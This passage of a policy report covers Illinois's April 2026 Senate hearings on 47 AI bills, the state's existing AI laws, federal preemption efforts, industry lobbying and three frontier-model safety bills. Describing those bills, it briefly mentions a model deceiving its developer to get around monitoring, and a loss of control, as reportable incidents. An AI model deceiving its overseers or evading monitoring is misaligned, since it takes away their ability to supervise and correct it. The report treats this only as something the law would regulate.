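# The Illinois Senate hearings of April 2026 on nearly 50 AI bills, and what became of the bills

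## How Illinois makes laws, and its AI rules before April 2026

On April 9 and 10, 2026, a subcommittee of the Illinois Senate held video hearings on 47 bills about artificial intelligence (AI), privacy, consumer protection, schools and data centers, without voting on any of them. The testimony helped shape a package of eight bills in May. The AI Safety Measures Act, which came out of that package, places safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

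When the senators held their hearings, Illinois already regulated AI in hiring, psychotherapy and faked images, and plaintiffs had used an older privacy law to challenge AI products. Four months earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and to withhold some federal money from states whose laws they judged onerous.

### How a bill becomes law

The Illinois legislature, the General Assembly, has a Senate with 59 members and a House of Representatives with 118. It works in two-year terms, as the League of Women Voters of Illinois explains in *How Laws Get Passed in Illinois*. The 104th General Assembly sits from January 2025 to January 2027, so a bill that stalls in the spring of 2026 can still pass in the autumn or the first days of January 2027.

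The Illinois General Assembly's record of *SB3312* (2026), one of the bills on the April list, illustrates the early steps a bill takes. (SB marks a bill that began in the Senate, HB one that began in the House.) Sen. Mary Edly-Allen filed it on February 3. The same day, the Senate gave it a first reading and referred it to Assignments, the committee that decides which other committee, if any, will consider a bill. In the House, the Rules Committee does this job. SB 3312 went to the Executive Committee on February 17 and to the AI and Social Media Subcommittee a day later. Committees work to deadlines, but the Senate can change them. It moved the deadline for SB 3312 from March 27 to April 24, and the hearings fell between the two dates.

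A committee can recommend a bill, recommend against it or take no action. It can also hold a subject-matter hearing, where it takes testimony without voting, and the April hearings were of this kind. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026) listed Sen. Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, as chair and Sen. Cristina Castro as vice-chair. It marked the 47 bills as "subject matter" and scheduled none for a vote. Cutinello's *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (2026) reported that Cunningham said he wanted to hear testimony and find the best way forward.

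Anyone may take a position on a bill by filing a witness slip, a short form on the legislature's website. People who want to speak must meet further requirements, according to the Illinois Public Health Association's *Illinois General Assembly 101*. Slips are not binding, but legislators and lobbyists look at who supports and who opposes a bill.

A bill that clears committee goes to the full chamber. The state constitution, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires each house to read a bill by title on three different days and pass it with a majority of all elected members, present or not, which is 30 votes in the Senate and 60 in the House. The second chamber then goes through the same steps. If it amends the bill, the first chamber must vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. According to the Illinois Legislative Research Unit's *How A Bill Becomes Law in Illinois*, if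 the first chamber refuses, the second can withdraw its amendments, or a conference committee can draft a compromise for both to approve.

The legislature then has 30 days to present the bill to the governor, who has 60 days to sign or veto it. If he does neither, the bill becomes law. Overriding a veto takes 71 votes in the House and 36 in the Senate, according to the ACLU of Illinois' *Illinois Legislature FAQ*. On May 30, 2025, the House concurred in the Senate's amendment to the bill on AI in therapy by 112 votes to none, with one member voting "present", according to Plural Policy (2025), a legislative tracking service. The bill reached Pritzker on June 24, and he signed it on August 1.

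That concurrence vote came one day before May 31, the deadline that shapes every spring session. Under the Illinois Constitution, a bill that passes after that date cannot take effect before June 1 of the next year unless three-fifths of the members of each chamber agree to an earlier date. Through May 31, a simple majority is enough. Negotiators therefore tend to reach deals in the last days of May, when a newly filed bill would have little time for three readings in each house. Lawmakers avoid this problem with shell bills, which are placeholders that a legislator files early and moves through the first stages. A shell bill often makes some trivial change to an existing statute. Once negotiators reach a deal, an amendment replaces the whole text, and the bill keeps its number and its completed readings. A bill's number can be more than a year older than its contents, and the public may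 have only days to read the version that becomes law.

### The AI rules already in force

Illinois had no general AI statute in April 2026. Its legislature had regulated AI one subject at a time, and most of the rules applied to people who use AI, such as employers, therapists and people who share images, rather than to the companies that develop AI models.

The Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) has the longest record in court of these laws, though it does not mention AI. Illinois enacted it in 2008 to control the collection of fingerprints, face scans, voiceprints and similar identifiers. Before a private company collects one, it must tell the person in writing, state the purpose and how long it will keep the data, and obtain a written release, according to the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2017). Any person "aggrieved" by a violation,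 in the words of Counsel Stack's *Illinois Statutes § 20* (2026), can sue to enforce the act and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method owes that person damages only once, but a class action on behalf of thousands of people can still be very expensive.

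Plaintiffs have now sued under the act over AI meeting assistants, programs that join a video call to record, transcribe and summarize it. In December 2025 a woman named Cruz sued Fireflies.ai in federal court in Illinois after attending an online meeting whose host, an Illinois nonprofit, had switched the assistant on. According to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* (2026), she argues that software able to tell one speaker from another must be making voiceprints. She alleges that the company published no schedule for retaining and destroying them, gave participants no written notice and obtained no written release, even from people like her who had never opened an account. Whether Fireflies collects voiceprints at all is still in dispute. *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, a 2026 survey of this and similar suits by the law firm Barnes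 & Thornburg, found that no court had yet ruled on the merits.

In *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*, Schweikert reported that Andrew Cunningham of the Illinois Chamber of Commerce (not the senator) called the state's laws "adaptive" and argued that people who misuse AI already face legal consequences. BIPA partly supports him. It applies to a product that nobody had in mind in 2008, but only because that product may collect a voiceprint, and it doesn't govern what a chatbot tells a child.

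The legislature wrote AI into employment law. It began in 2019 with the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which requires employers who use AI to assess video interviews to notify applicants, explain how the AI works and get their consent, according to JD Supra. Pritzker signed a broader law, HB 3773, in August 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, as the law is now known, an employer commits a civil rights violation by using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on the basis of a protected class, such as race or sex. The rule covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and the terms of a job. A worker does not have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate, only that the AI had that effect. Employers also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected class,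 and they must tell employees when they use AI for these decisions. The law can apply to a business with only one employee in Illinois.

HB 3773 has no enforcement scheme of its own. Workers rely on the existing procedures under the Illinois Human Rights Act, which are an administrative charge or a civil suit in state court, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*. The Illinois Department of Human Rights must adopt rules on when and how employers give the notice, but it had adopted none by the April hearings. Draft rules still had to go through formal rulemaking and win approval from the Joint Committee on Administrative Rules, a panel of legislators, as the Illinois State Association of Counties noted in *Navigating the Future of Fair Hiring* (2026).

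The missing rules left open at least one large question, whether employers must notify job applicants, the people screening software sorts. The statute requires notice to "an employee", while the draft rules would have extended the duty to applicants. The Chamber's Cunningham told Schweikert that complying without rules could be "extraordinarily cumbersome". The Illinois Department of Human Rights formally proposed rules on May 15 in *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) but withdrew them within weeks, citing a need for "continued collaboration with other state agencies" in a statement quoted by Ogletree Deakins (2026). The statute itself still bound employers, as the law firm Seyfarth stressed in *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026).

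The 2025 therapy law is stricter, and a state regulator enforces it. *Public Act 104-0054* forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and similar support. If they record or transcribe a session for such a tool, they must first explain the tool's purpose in writing and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one.

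Neil Parikh, a cofounder of the AI therapy company Slingshot AI, objected that the ban would cut off about 1,500 Illinois users and did not define a safe system, as Bishop (2025) reported in *Pritzker signs 124 bill impacting Chicago pensions, AI, buses, bicycles and more*. The law's scope is also somewhat unclear. It exempts self-help material that does not "purport to offer" therapy, but it defines therapy broadly enough to include services that "improve" a person's mental health. The text does not settle whether a companion chatbot, one built for social or emotional conversation, may comfort a distressed user for hours if it never calls itself a therapist.

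Illinois has regulated AI-made images and voices through several acts. The first, which Pritzker signed in July 2023, lets people sue over sexual "deepfakes" of themselves shared without their consent, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Illinois ‘Deepfake’ Law Penalizes Sharing Altered Sexual Images* (2023). It added "digitally altered" images to an existing law on revenge pornography. Labeling the picture as fake is no defense, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2123*, and a court can issue a restraining order as well as award damages. A 2024 act added criminal liability by applying the state's child pornography offenses to AI-generated images that involve real children or are obscene, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul’s Legislation on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

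Two more acts of 2024 protect a person's voice and likeness outside the sexual context. Since January 1, 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0836* has prohibited people from knowingly distributing an unauthorized "digital replica", meaning a recording that a reasonable person would take for the real individual. The person imitated, the heirs of someone who has died, or a record company with an exclusive contract can sue. Exceptions include news, satire and political campaigns, and an online host can avoid liability if it acts quickly to remove the material once it knows about it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0830* covers performers' contracts. A clause that lets a company use a replica in place of work the person would have done is unenforceable if both the clause does not reasonably describe the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer negotiating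 the license nor a union contract covering replicas.

### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its main justification is the patchwork argument, that fifty different sets of state rules make compliance costly, especially for start-ups. The order adds that some state laws reach beyond state borders and that others push ideological bias into AI models. Its example of bias is a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which the White House says could force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Illinois's employment law also uses discriminatory effect as its test, so it is open to much the same complaint.

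The U.S. Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include at least those that make models alter truthful outputs and those that compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Federal lawyers might argue that the second category includes the safety disclosures that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require of leading AI developers. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices displaces state law.

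States with laws on the Commerce list were to lose eligibility for some money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend high-speed internet. The money at stake was the program's "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies were to review their discretionary grants and decide whether they could require a state not to pass such laws, or to promise not to enforce them while the grant lasted.

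None of this repeals a state statute. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but only the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that agencies issue under authority from Congress have that power. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The task force can ask a judge to strike down an Illinois law, for instance as an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce, but the law stands unless the judge agrees. Conditions on grants also depend on what Congress has allowed, and the order applies the broadband condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The White House needed legislation to displace state AI laws broadly, and the order directed two presidential advisers to draft a proposal.

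That proposal would leave certain subjects to the states, including child safety, most rules on data center infrastructure, and state governments' own use of AI. Many of the April bills dealt with minors or data centers and so looked fairly safe, but the exemptions did not cover those on the most powerful models. The exemptions also limit only what the White House would ask of Congress. The order does not apply them to the task force, which could still sue over a child-safety law. Schweikert reported that, as of mid-April, the Justice Department had not sued any state over its AI rules.

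### AI money in the March primaries

AI companies and their investors were also spending on Illinois elections. They spent the most on the March 17 Democratic primaries for the US House, through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit. One of them, Think Big, belongs to Leading the Future, a group that opposes heavy regulation and is funded by OpenAI stakeholders and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* put spending by Leading the Future's side at $1.43 million for Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost in the 2nd District, and $1.14 million for Melissa Bean, who won in the 8th.

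Another AI-funded committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent about $1 million opposing Jackson, according to CBS News' *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in the Illinois primary elections*. Its funder, the AI company Anthropic, favors some safety regulation, so the two committees represented different views within the industry. The advertising rarely mentioned AI and focused on opposition to Trump, so the results are weak evidence of what Illinois Democrats think about regulating the technology. State Rep. La Shawn Ford, who had supported AI regulation in Springfield, won his 7th District congressional primary despite the roughly $2.5 million that the super PAC Fairshake spent against him, but that money came from the cryptocurrency industry.

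The races for the General Assembly had a more direct bearing on the bills. According to Illinois Public Media's *Super PAC scorecard*, a committee backed by Meta, Facebook's parent company, spent about $750,000 on four legislative candidates, one of whom won. The winner, Paul Kendrick, was nominated for a Chicago seat. The three who lost included Rep. Jamie Andrade, a sitting House member.

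## The two days of hearings: the bills, the witnesses and the case against state rules

The Senate's AI and Social Media Subcommittee, part of its Executive Committee, met by video on Thursday, April 9, at 1:30 p.m. and on Friday at noon. The Illinois General Assembly had posted both hearing notices on March 26, which gave people two weeks to file witness slips or ask to speak. Witnesses needed advance approval and testified over Zoom.

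The Thursday notice listed all 47 bills. For Friday the Illinois General Assembly listed 46 of them again, leaving out only SB 3368, a bill on liability for chatbot answers that Sen. Sue Rezin, a Morris Republican, presented on the first day. Neither notice sorted the bills by subject. Cutinello, who covered the Thursday sitting, described a panel on AI and seven bills on models and chatbots. (One of them, Sen. Rachel Ventura's product liability bill, appears in that report as SB 2502. Its number is SB 3502.)

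Many of the witnesses whose testimony is on record came from trade associations, including policy staff from TechNet, the Software and Information Industry Association and the Business Software Alliance. The subcommittee also heard from Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who argued for regulation, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale.

Accounts of how long the hearings lasted differ slightly. Schweikert (2026), in *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*, put the total at nearly 11 hours "over several days". Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, counted "two marathon subject matter hearings", and the Friday notice listed no further ones. The 11 hours therefore probably refer to the two April hearings, an average of about five and a half hours per hearing and roughly 14 minutes per bill. The Illinois Senate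 Democrats later credited their May package to "months of hearings", which must include other work besides these two afternoons.

### The 47 bills

The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media*, a record of the subcommittee's business, includes 55 bills, eight of which were not on the list for the April hearings. Four of those eight had the same or nearly the same short title as bills on the list. Ventura, a Joliet Democrat, sponsored nine of the 47 listed bills, more than anyone else. Republicans sponsored seven, including five by Rezin.

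The bills fall roughly into eight groups, though several could fit in more than one. For example, SB 3027, on AI in health care pricing, could be grouped with either the health bills or the pricing bills. Frontier models, in the first row, are the most advanced general-purpose AI models.

| Subject | Number | Senate bills | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of frontier models | 3 | 3261, 3312, 3444 | SB 3312 would make large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk |
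| Chatbots, liability and disclosure | 6 | 2995, 3262, 3263, 3368, 3384, 3502 | SB 3384 would require a protocol for chatbot users who express suicidal thoughts |
| Social media and age checks | 7 | 2823, 3046, 3264, 3454, 3945, 3977, 4046 | SB 3977 would build age checks into operating systems |
| Personal data | 9 | 1858, 1995, 2273, 2875, 2994, 3180, 3278, 3603, 3890 | SB 1858 would keep criminal justice data from federal immigration authorities |
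| Pricing and tickets | 5 | 1996, 2255, 3027, 3602, 3678 | SB 3602 would ban bots that buy tickets |
| Work, health care, schools, civil rights and an impact study | 9 | 2927, 2993, 3358, 3364, 3492, 3571, 3601, 3702, 3735 | SB 3702 deals with registered nurses' use of AI |
| Data centers and related matters | 7 | 2181, 3030, 3120, 3761, 3830, 4004, 4016 | SB 2181 deals with reporting by data centers |
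| Marriage Act | 1 | 3901 | SB 3901 would have courts check for AI-generated evidence |

AI is less prominent in these bills than news reports of "AI bills" suggest. Only 16 of the 47 short titles name it. SB 3368 and SB 3901 also deal with AI under other titles, so at least 18 bills address it expressly. Between four and 29 never mention it.

Two of those four concern immigration enforcement. The *Privacy of Criminal Justice Data Act*, the first part of SB 1858, would require companies that store or buy criminal justice data from Illinois agencies to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they will not share it with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. SB 1995, as rewritten by *Amendment to Senate Bill 1995* (2026), would stop state and local agencies from asking about immigration status unless another law or a court requires it. It would also restrict them from disclosing personal information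 to anyone seeking it for immigration enforcement.

The other two bills concern software that recommends rents to competing landlords. Neither names AI, but a landlord using an AI pricing tool could violate either one if it became law. The *Preventing Algorithmic Rent Fixing in the Rental Housing Market Act* (SB 1996) applies to any "system, software, or process that uses computation", which is broad enough to include a spreadsheet. *SB3678* (2026) covers recommendations based on competitors' nonpublic data, including those from a "computational or algorithmic system".

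Age checks similarly matter to both chatbot companies and social networks. SB 3977 would create a Children's Social Media Safety Act and give operating system providers until January 1, 2028 to add an age check to account setup, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3977*.

Edly-Allen's SB 3901 would add a one-sentence rule to the state's law on marriage and divorce, requiring courts to evaluate whether AI may have generated the evidence that parties put forward in these cases. The bill uses the definition of AI in the Illinois Human Rights Act. The official summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3901* (2026) warns of fabricated evidence and says it is particularly harmful in family cases because of the emotion involved.

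According to the bill's summary, a court would carry out the review when either party asks. The text contains no such condition, so judges would apparently have to do it in every case. The text also doesn't specify what they should do with evidence that turns out to be AI-generated. The bill as filed cited "Supreme Court Rule 901", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 3901* (2026) changed to Illinois Rule of Evidence 901. That rule covers authentication, which requires a party to show that an item is what the party says it is.

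### AI in state government

A single Senate subcommittee held the hearings of April 9 and 10, and none of the short titles on its list concerns how state agencies use AI. Schweikert reported that committees "in both chambers" had heard bills on AI in state government and certain industries, but this describes the wider work of the General Assembly.

The main bills on that subject were in the House. *HB3567* would bar a state agency, or anyone acting for it, from using an automated decision-making system for specified functions without "continuous meaningful human review". The agency would also have to assess the system's impact. The bill went back to the House Rules Committee on March 27, two weeks before the Senate hearings.

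A second bill would extend the idea to public employers and their contractors. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4980* covers purchasing as well as use, so an employer could not authorize buying a system for the specified functions unless people would keep reviewing its decisions. The Illinois State Association of Counties (ISACo) opposes the bill and classes it as a mandate on its position page, *Human Control of AI Act* (2026). HB 4980 returned to the Rules Committee on April 17.

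A milder House bill, HB 3646, concerns an AI task force at the state's Department of Innovation and Technology. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, an online bill tracker, lists it as having passed the House. A Senate proposal that was not on the April list, Sen. Sally Turner's *SB1366* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), would bar state agencies from using AI except as the technology department's rules allow. The department would have until the start of 2028 to adopt those rules.

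The House was also considering how to regulate private companies' AI, largely apart from the Senate. Moore reported that Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch had set up a working group of House Democrats, led by Rep. Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, to agree on an approach. The Center Square's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026) describes four bills taken up at a House hearing in the spring, on safety plans for AI developers, algorithmic pricing, political deepfakes and liability for chatbot harm. The first, HB 4705, was the House version of Edly-Allen's SB 3261.

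### The patchwork argument

The objection raised in both chambers was about who should write the rules. Schweikert reported that Jarrett Catlin, TechNet's adviser on state AI policy, told the senators the group's "core concern" was a patchwork of rules that would make Illinois a "compliance outlier". Catlin wanted incentives for responsible behavior instead of a single compliance regime for every company.

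The case against state rules is roughly that differences between them make it more expensive to offer the same AI product across the country, as companies usually do. If Illinois defines a covered product differently from California, or sets a different deadline for reporting an incident, a company can run a separate process for Illinois, apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, or leave Illinois. The first two options cost money, and much of that cost (lawyers, record-keeping, new procedures) is not proportionally lower for a smaller business. According to Cutinello, Catlin stressed the burden on smaller companies and warned that some companies might stop operating in Illinois.

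State rules were already something of a patchwork. Emily Dickens of the Society for Human Resource Management, whose members lobbied in Springfield in March, told Schweikert that Illinois was one of 19 states that had begun to regulate AI use to some extent.

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, made a more detailed case to the subcommittee. Pensyl (2026), in *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, called a single national law the most effective approach but accepted that states were taking the lead, as they had on consumer privacy. But Pensyl argued that rules on the safety of frontier models belong in one national law because they touch national security. On other subjects, Pensyl asked Illinois to make its law "interoperable" with rules elsewhere, so that a company could run one compliance program across its markets.

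Two privacy bills, SB 2875 and SB 3890, would let consumers obtain a list of the specific third parties that had received their data. Pensyl preferred a duty to disclose only the categories of recipients, which the testimony described as consistent with other state privacy laws. Because of this small difference between states, a business might need much more detailed records to answer requests in Illinois. But uniform rules could also put consumers at a disadvantage, since a company's name may be far more useful to them than a category.

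Pensyl also wanted the attorney general to have sole power to enforce any AI law, because private lawsuits could lead courts to interpret the same duty differently. In a statement on the day of the first hearing, another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, similarly urged the state to match existing privacy frameworks and avoid "unnecessary fragmentation", and warned that private suits could be especially costly for start-ups (CCIA, 2026).

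These arguments support two different courses for Illinois. The legislature should wait for Congress if AI needs one national law, but it can act now by copying another state's law if the problem is that state laws differ. Industry witnesses recommended both courses, and by recommending the second they conceded a good deal to supporters of state regulation.

The Illinois Chamber of Commerce relied less on differences between states in its argument. Its lobbyist, Andrew Cunningham, defended the state's existing laws and told Capitol News Illinois that small businesses with limited budgets increasingly rely on AI to compete. He also cited the employment law's missing rules as a sign of how hard it is to implement broad AI legislation. That is a fair complaint about vague or unfinished law, but a single federal statute could have the same defect.

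The most direct challenge to the small-company argument came in the House. Zach Kahn of the American Innovators Network opposed HB 5044, the chatbot liability bill, arguing that state-by-state standards could hurt start-ups and favor large technology companies. Rep. Daniel Didech answered that every carmaker has to install seat belts, whatever its size. The Center Square reported that Kahn then agreed that core safety rules matter and narrowed the objection to strict and broad liability, which could fall disproportionately on small firms. HB 5044 as introduced did not define harm, so Kahn had some reason to worry about its breadth.

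The argument is weaker against bills that exempt small companies. According to Cutinello, SB 3261 would apply to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and to chatbot developers with at least $25 million. A start-up below those thresholds would not have to comply, though it might still be affected if a larger supplier changed its product.

Catlin's warning about companies leaving is harder to judge. The 2025 therapy law put one company's Illinois users at risk of being cut off, but that law bans a service outright. A company that only has to publish a safety plan has much less reason to give up its Illinois customers.

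### The senators' replies

Edly-Allen answered by pointing to social media. She told the hearing that government had failed to put guardrails on it and that "we cannot afford to get AI wrong" as well. The subcommittee's list of bills gave her some support, since senators were still proposing age limits and new rules for social media feeds in 2026, long after the platforms had become part of daily life. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months, she told Moore in May, so a legislature that waits as long as it did with social media will start even further behind.

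The comparison with social media is a good argument against delay. It does not settle which government should act, since a supporter of one national law could accept all of it. The failure to regulate social media also does not show that the particular rules on the April list would work.

Rezin rejected the idea that regulation and innovation were opposed, and said she was concerned with protecting minors as technology moved faster than the law. Wisor argued that the harms had already begun. He told the subcommittee that at least seven families had sued AI companies over the suicides of children who had used chatbots, and that at least three leading developers had disclosed that their models might give real help to novices trying to build biological weapons.

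Ramakrishnan's testimony is also relevant to the patchwork argument. The professor said that many of the early chatbot suits rely on "the common law in various states", which judges have developed case by case. In his view, these suits were "absolutely" not enough, but they provided a basis for later statutes. They also show that state law can apply to AI without an AI statute. If Illinois had passed nothing, developers would still have faced the negligence and product liability rules of fifty states, with less warning of what each required. Only a federal law that also displaced those claims would make the rules uniform, and it would take away a remedy that injured people now have.

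The senators' most practical reply was that Washington was not acting. Industry witnesses had urged them to wait, but Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the president had issued an order in December to discourage state rules before any federal ones existed to replace them. "Not much is happening at all in Washington," Cunningham told Schweikert in May, when the Senate Democrats announced their package. He said they would go ahead despite federal threats, which included the possible loss of broadband money.

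Some bills left room for Congress to take over. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), Cunningham's own bill on frontier models, would cease to apply if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. It would also treat a developer as complying if it agreed to follow the European Union's safety rules or reached a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A clause that yields to federal law addresses the fear that state law will obstruct a national standard, but it does not resolve differences between states in the meantime.

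By May the senators had largely taken the industry's second piece of advice. They modeled bills in the package on laws in California and New York to create what Cunningham called a "de facto national standard". Moore's statehouse sources said companies would rather have matching state laws than a patchwork, although Anthropic and OpenAI would both prefer a single federal law. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary used a similar phrase, "a de facto nationwide approach", in a statement supporting SB 315, the package's frontier model bill.

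This plan suited OpenAI, which was lobbying for safety laws that the industry could accept in a "critical mass" of states because its efforts in Congress had stalled, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political work, calls the strategy "reverse federalism". After Illinois enacted its law, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) presented the three states' laws as steps toward a common baseline. Matching laws reduce compliance costs, but they also let the companies that helped shape the first law influence the ones that copy it.

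Unlike the California and New York laws, SB 315 would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called this the first such requirement and described the three states' laws as "essentially a national framework". Illinois had become an outlier on this point, as Catlin had feared, with the support of the two developers most directly affected.

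### What the 40% estimate rests on

Cunningham supported the idea of a de facto standard with an estimate, telling Schweikert that "we believe" California, New York and Illinois "will cover about 40% of the AI market in the United States". He gave no source and did not define the market, and no published calculation appears to support the figure.

The three states' share of the AI market depends heavily on how the market is measured. They had about 22% of the US population at the 2020 census, so their share of users would be well below 40% unless their residents use AI far more than other Americans do. Their share of business spending on AI could be higher, since all three have large corporate economies. If the market means the companies that develop the leading models, the share would be much higher than 40%, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California,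 but Illinois would add almost nothing to it.

The exact share matters less than Cunningham's remark implies. A developer with customers in Illinois must follow Illinois law whether the state accounts for 4% of its sales or 14%. Market size matters mainly because it affects whether a developer complies or leaves. A company might leave Illinois alone to avoid an unusual rule, but it could hardly leave California, New York and Illinois together. Once it has written a safety plan for those three states, it can use the same plan in the other 47 with little extra work. A few state laws can therefore set national practice, whether the states' combined share is 25% or 40%.

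Critics object to that result. An essay published by the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that neither population nor economic power entitles a state to act in place of the federal government. In the essay's example, Virginia had about a fifth of the population at the country's founding but no more authority over national matters than Delaware. On this view, a larger market share makes the problem worse because it allows three legislatures to set terms for people who cannot vote them out. Supporters can reply that Illinois is regulating products sold to its own residents, and that companies choose for themselves whether to follow the same practices elsewhere.

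## Three rival bills for the developers of the most powerful models

Three of the 47 bills concerned the companies that develop frontier models. Edly-Allen's SB 3261 and SB 3312 would have imposed safety duties on these companies and let the state fine them for violations. Cunningham's SB 3444 offered developers protection from lawsuits over the worst disasters if they published certain safety documents. Cutinello described it as an OpenAI initiative.

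All three bills identify frontier models mainly by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). SB 3444 would also have covered any model with a computing cost above $100 million.

| | SB 3261 | SB 3312 | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue; chatbot providers with at least $25 million | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Nobody, but any frontier developer could qualify for the shield |
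| Scale of disaster | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same as SB 3261 | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage |
| What developers publish | Safety and child protection plan; summaries of risk assessments | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Safety protocol and a report on each new model, as conditions of the shield |
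| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 15 days | To the state emergency agency within 15 days | None |
| Imminent danger to life | To a suitable authority within 24 hours | Same as SB 3261 | None |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, or $50,000 for chatbot providers | $1 million per violation | None stated |
| Lawsuits over a disaster | Unchanged | Unchanged | Blocked for a qualifying developer that was not reckless or worse |

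### The duties in SB 3261 and SB 3312

SB 3312 was the milder of Edly-Allen's two bills and seems to have started as a copy of California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) still refers to reporting incidents "to the State of California".

Under SB 3312, a large developer would have to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The company would explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. It would also explain how it secures its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The company would review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Smaller frontier developers would have to report incidents and publish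 basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, but the state could fine only large developers.

SB 3312 lets a company set its own standard, as long as it describes the standard and follows it. SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, goes further by requiring a plan that, "if successfully implemented," would "prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk". It also bars large developers from using or releasing a frontier model that would pose such a risk. The attorney general could therefore sue a company over a weak plan or a dangerous release, even if the company had kept all its promises. But the bill does not say what makes a risk unreasonable, so judges would have had to decide. The maximum fine of $1 million is also only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer in this group, and a far smaller share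 for the largest.

SB 3261 would also have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to assess whether they had followed their plans, whether any part of the plans was too vague to judge, and whether they had made false statements or unreasonable redactions. The attorney general could have read the full report on request. Employees would have had an anonymous channel for raising safety concerns, with monthly updates on what the company was doing about them.

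SB 3261 and SB 3312 have the same reporting deadlines but define a critical safety incident differently. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, SB 3261 would give the developer 15 days to report the theft, even if nobody had been hurt. SB 3312 would require a report only if the theft had led to death or bodily injury, when a warning would be much less useful. SB 3261 also covers a loss of control that injures nobody but shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, while SB 3312 again requires death or injury. Both bills would require a report if a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happened outside a test and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

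SB 3312 would exempt incident reports from the state's Freedom of Information Act but require the emergency agency to publish anonymized totals each year from 2028. SB 3261 has neither provision. SB 3312 also includes an unrelated plan for ILCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, if the legislature funded it.

The child protection half of SB 3261 targeted companies whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. They would have to publish a plan to prevent their chatbots from causing a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress, and report deaths and injuries within 15 days. But the definitions might have weakened these duties. A "child safety risk" could arise only from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operated, so a company running a popular companion chatbot on someone else's model arguably had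 no such risk to plan for. An injury was reportable only if the chatbot had behaved in a way that would count as intentional or reckless in a human, so a company would have had to reach a damaging conclusion about its own product before it had to report an injury.

SB 3261 provides for fines that the attorney general would seek in court, and it gives families no new right to sue. The bill has no rule making developers liable when a model seriously harms a child, although Munis (2026) wrote in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that it would.

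### How the shield in SB 3444 would have worked

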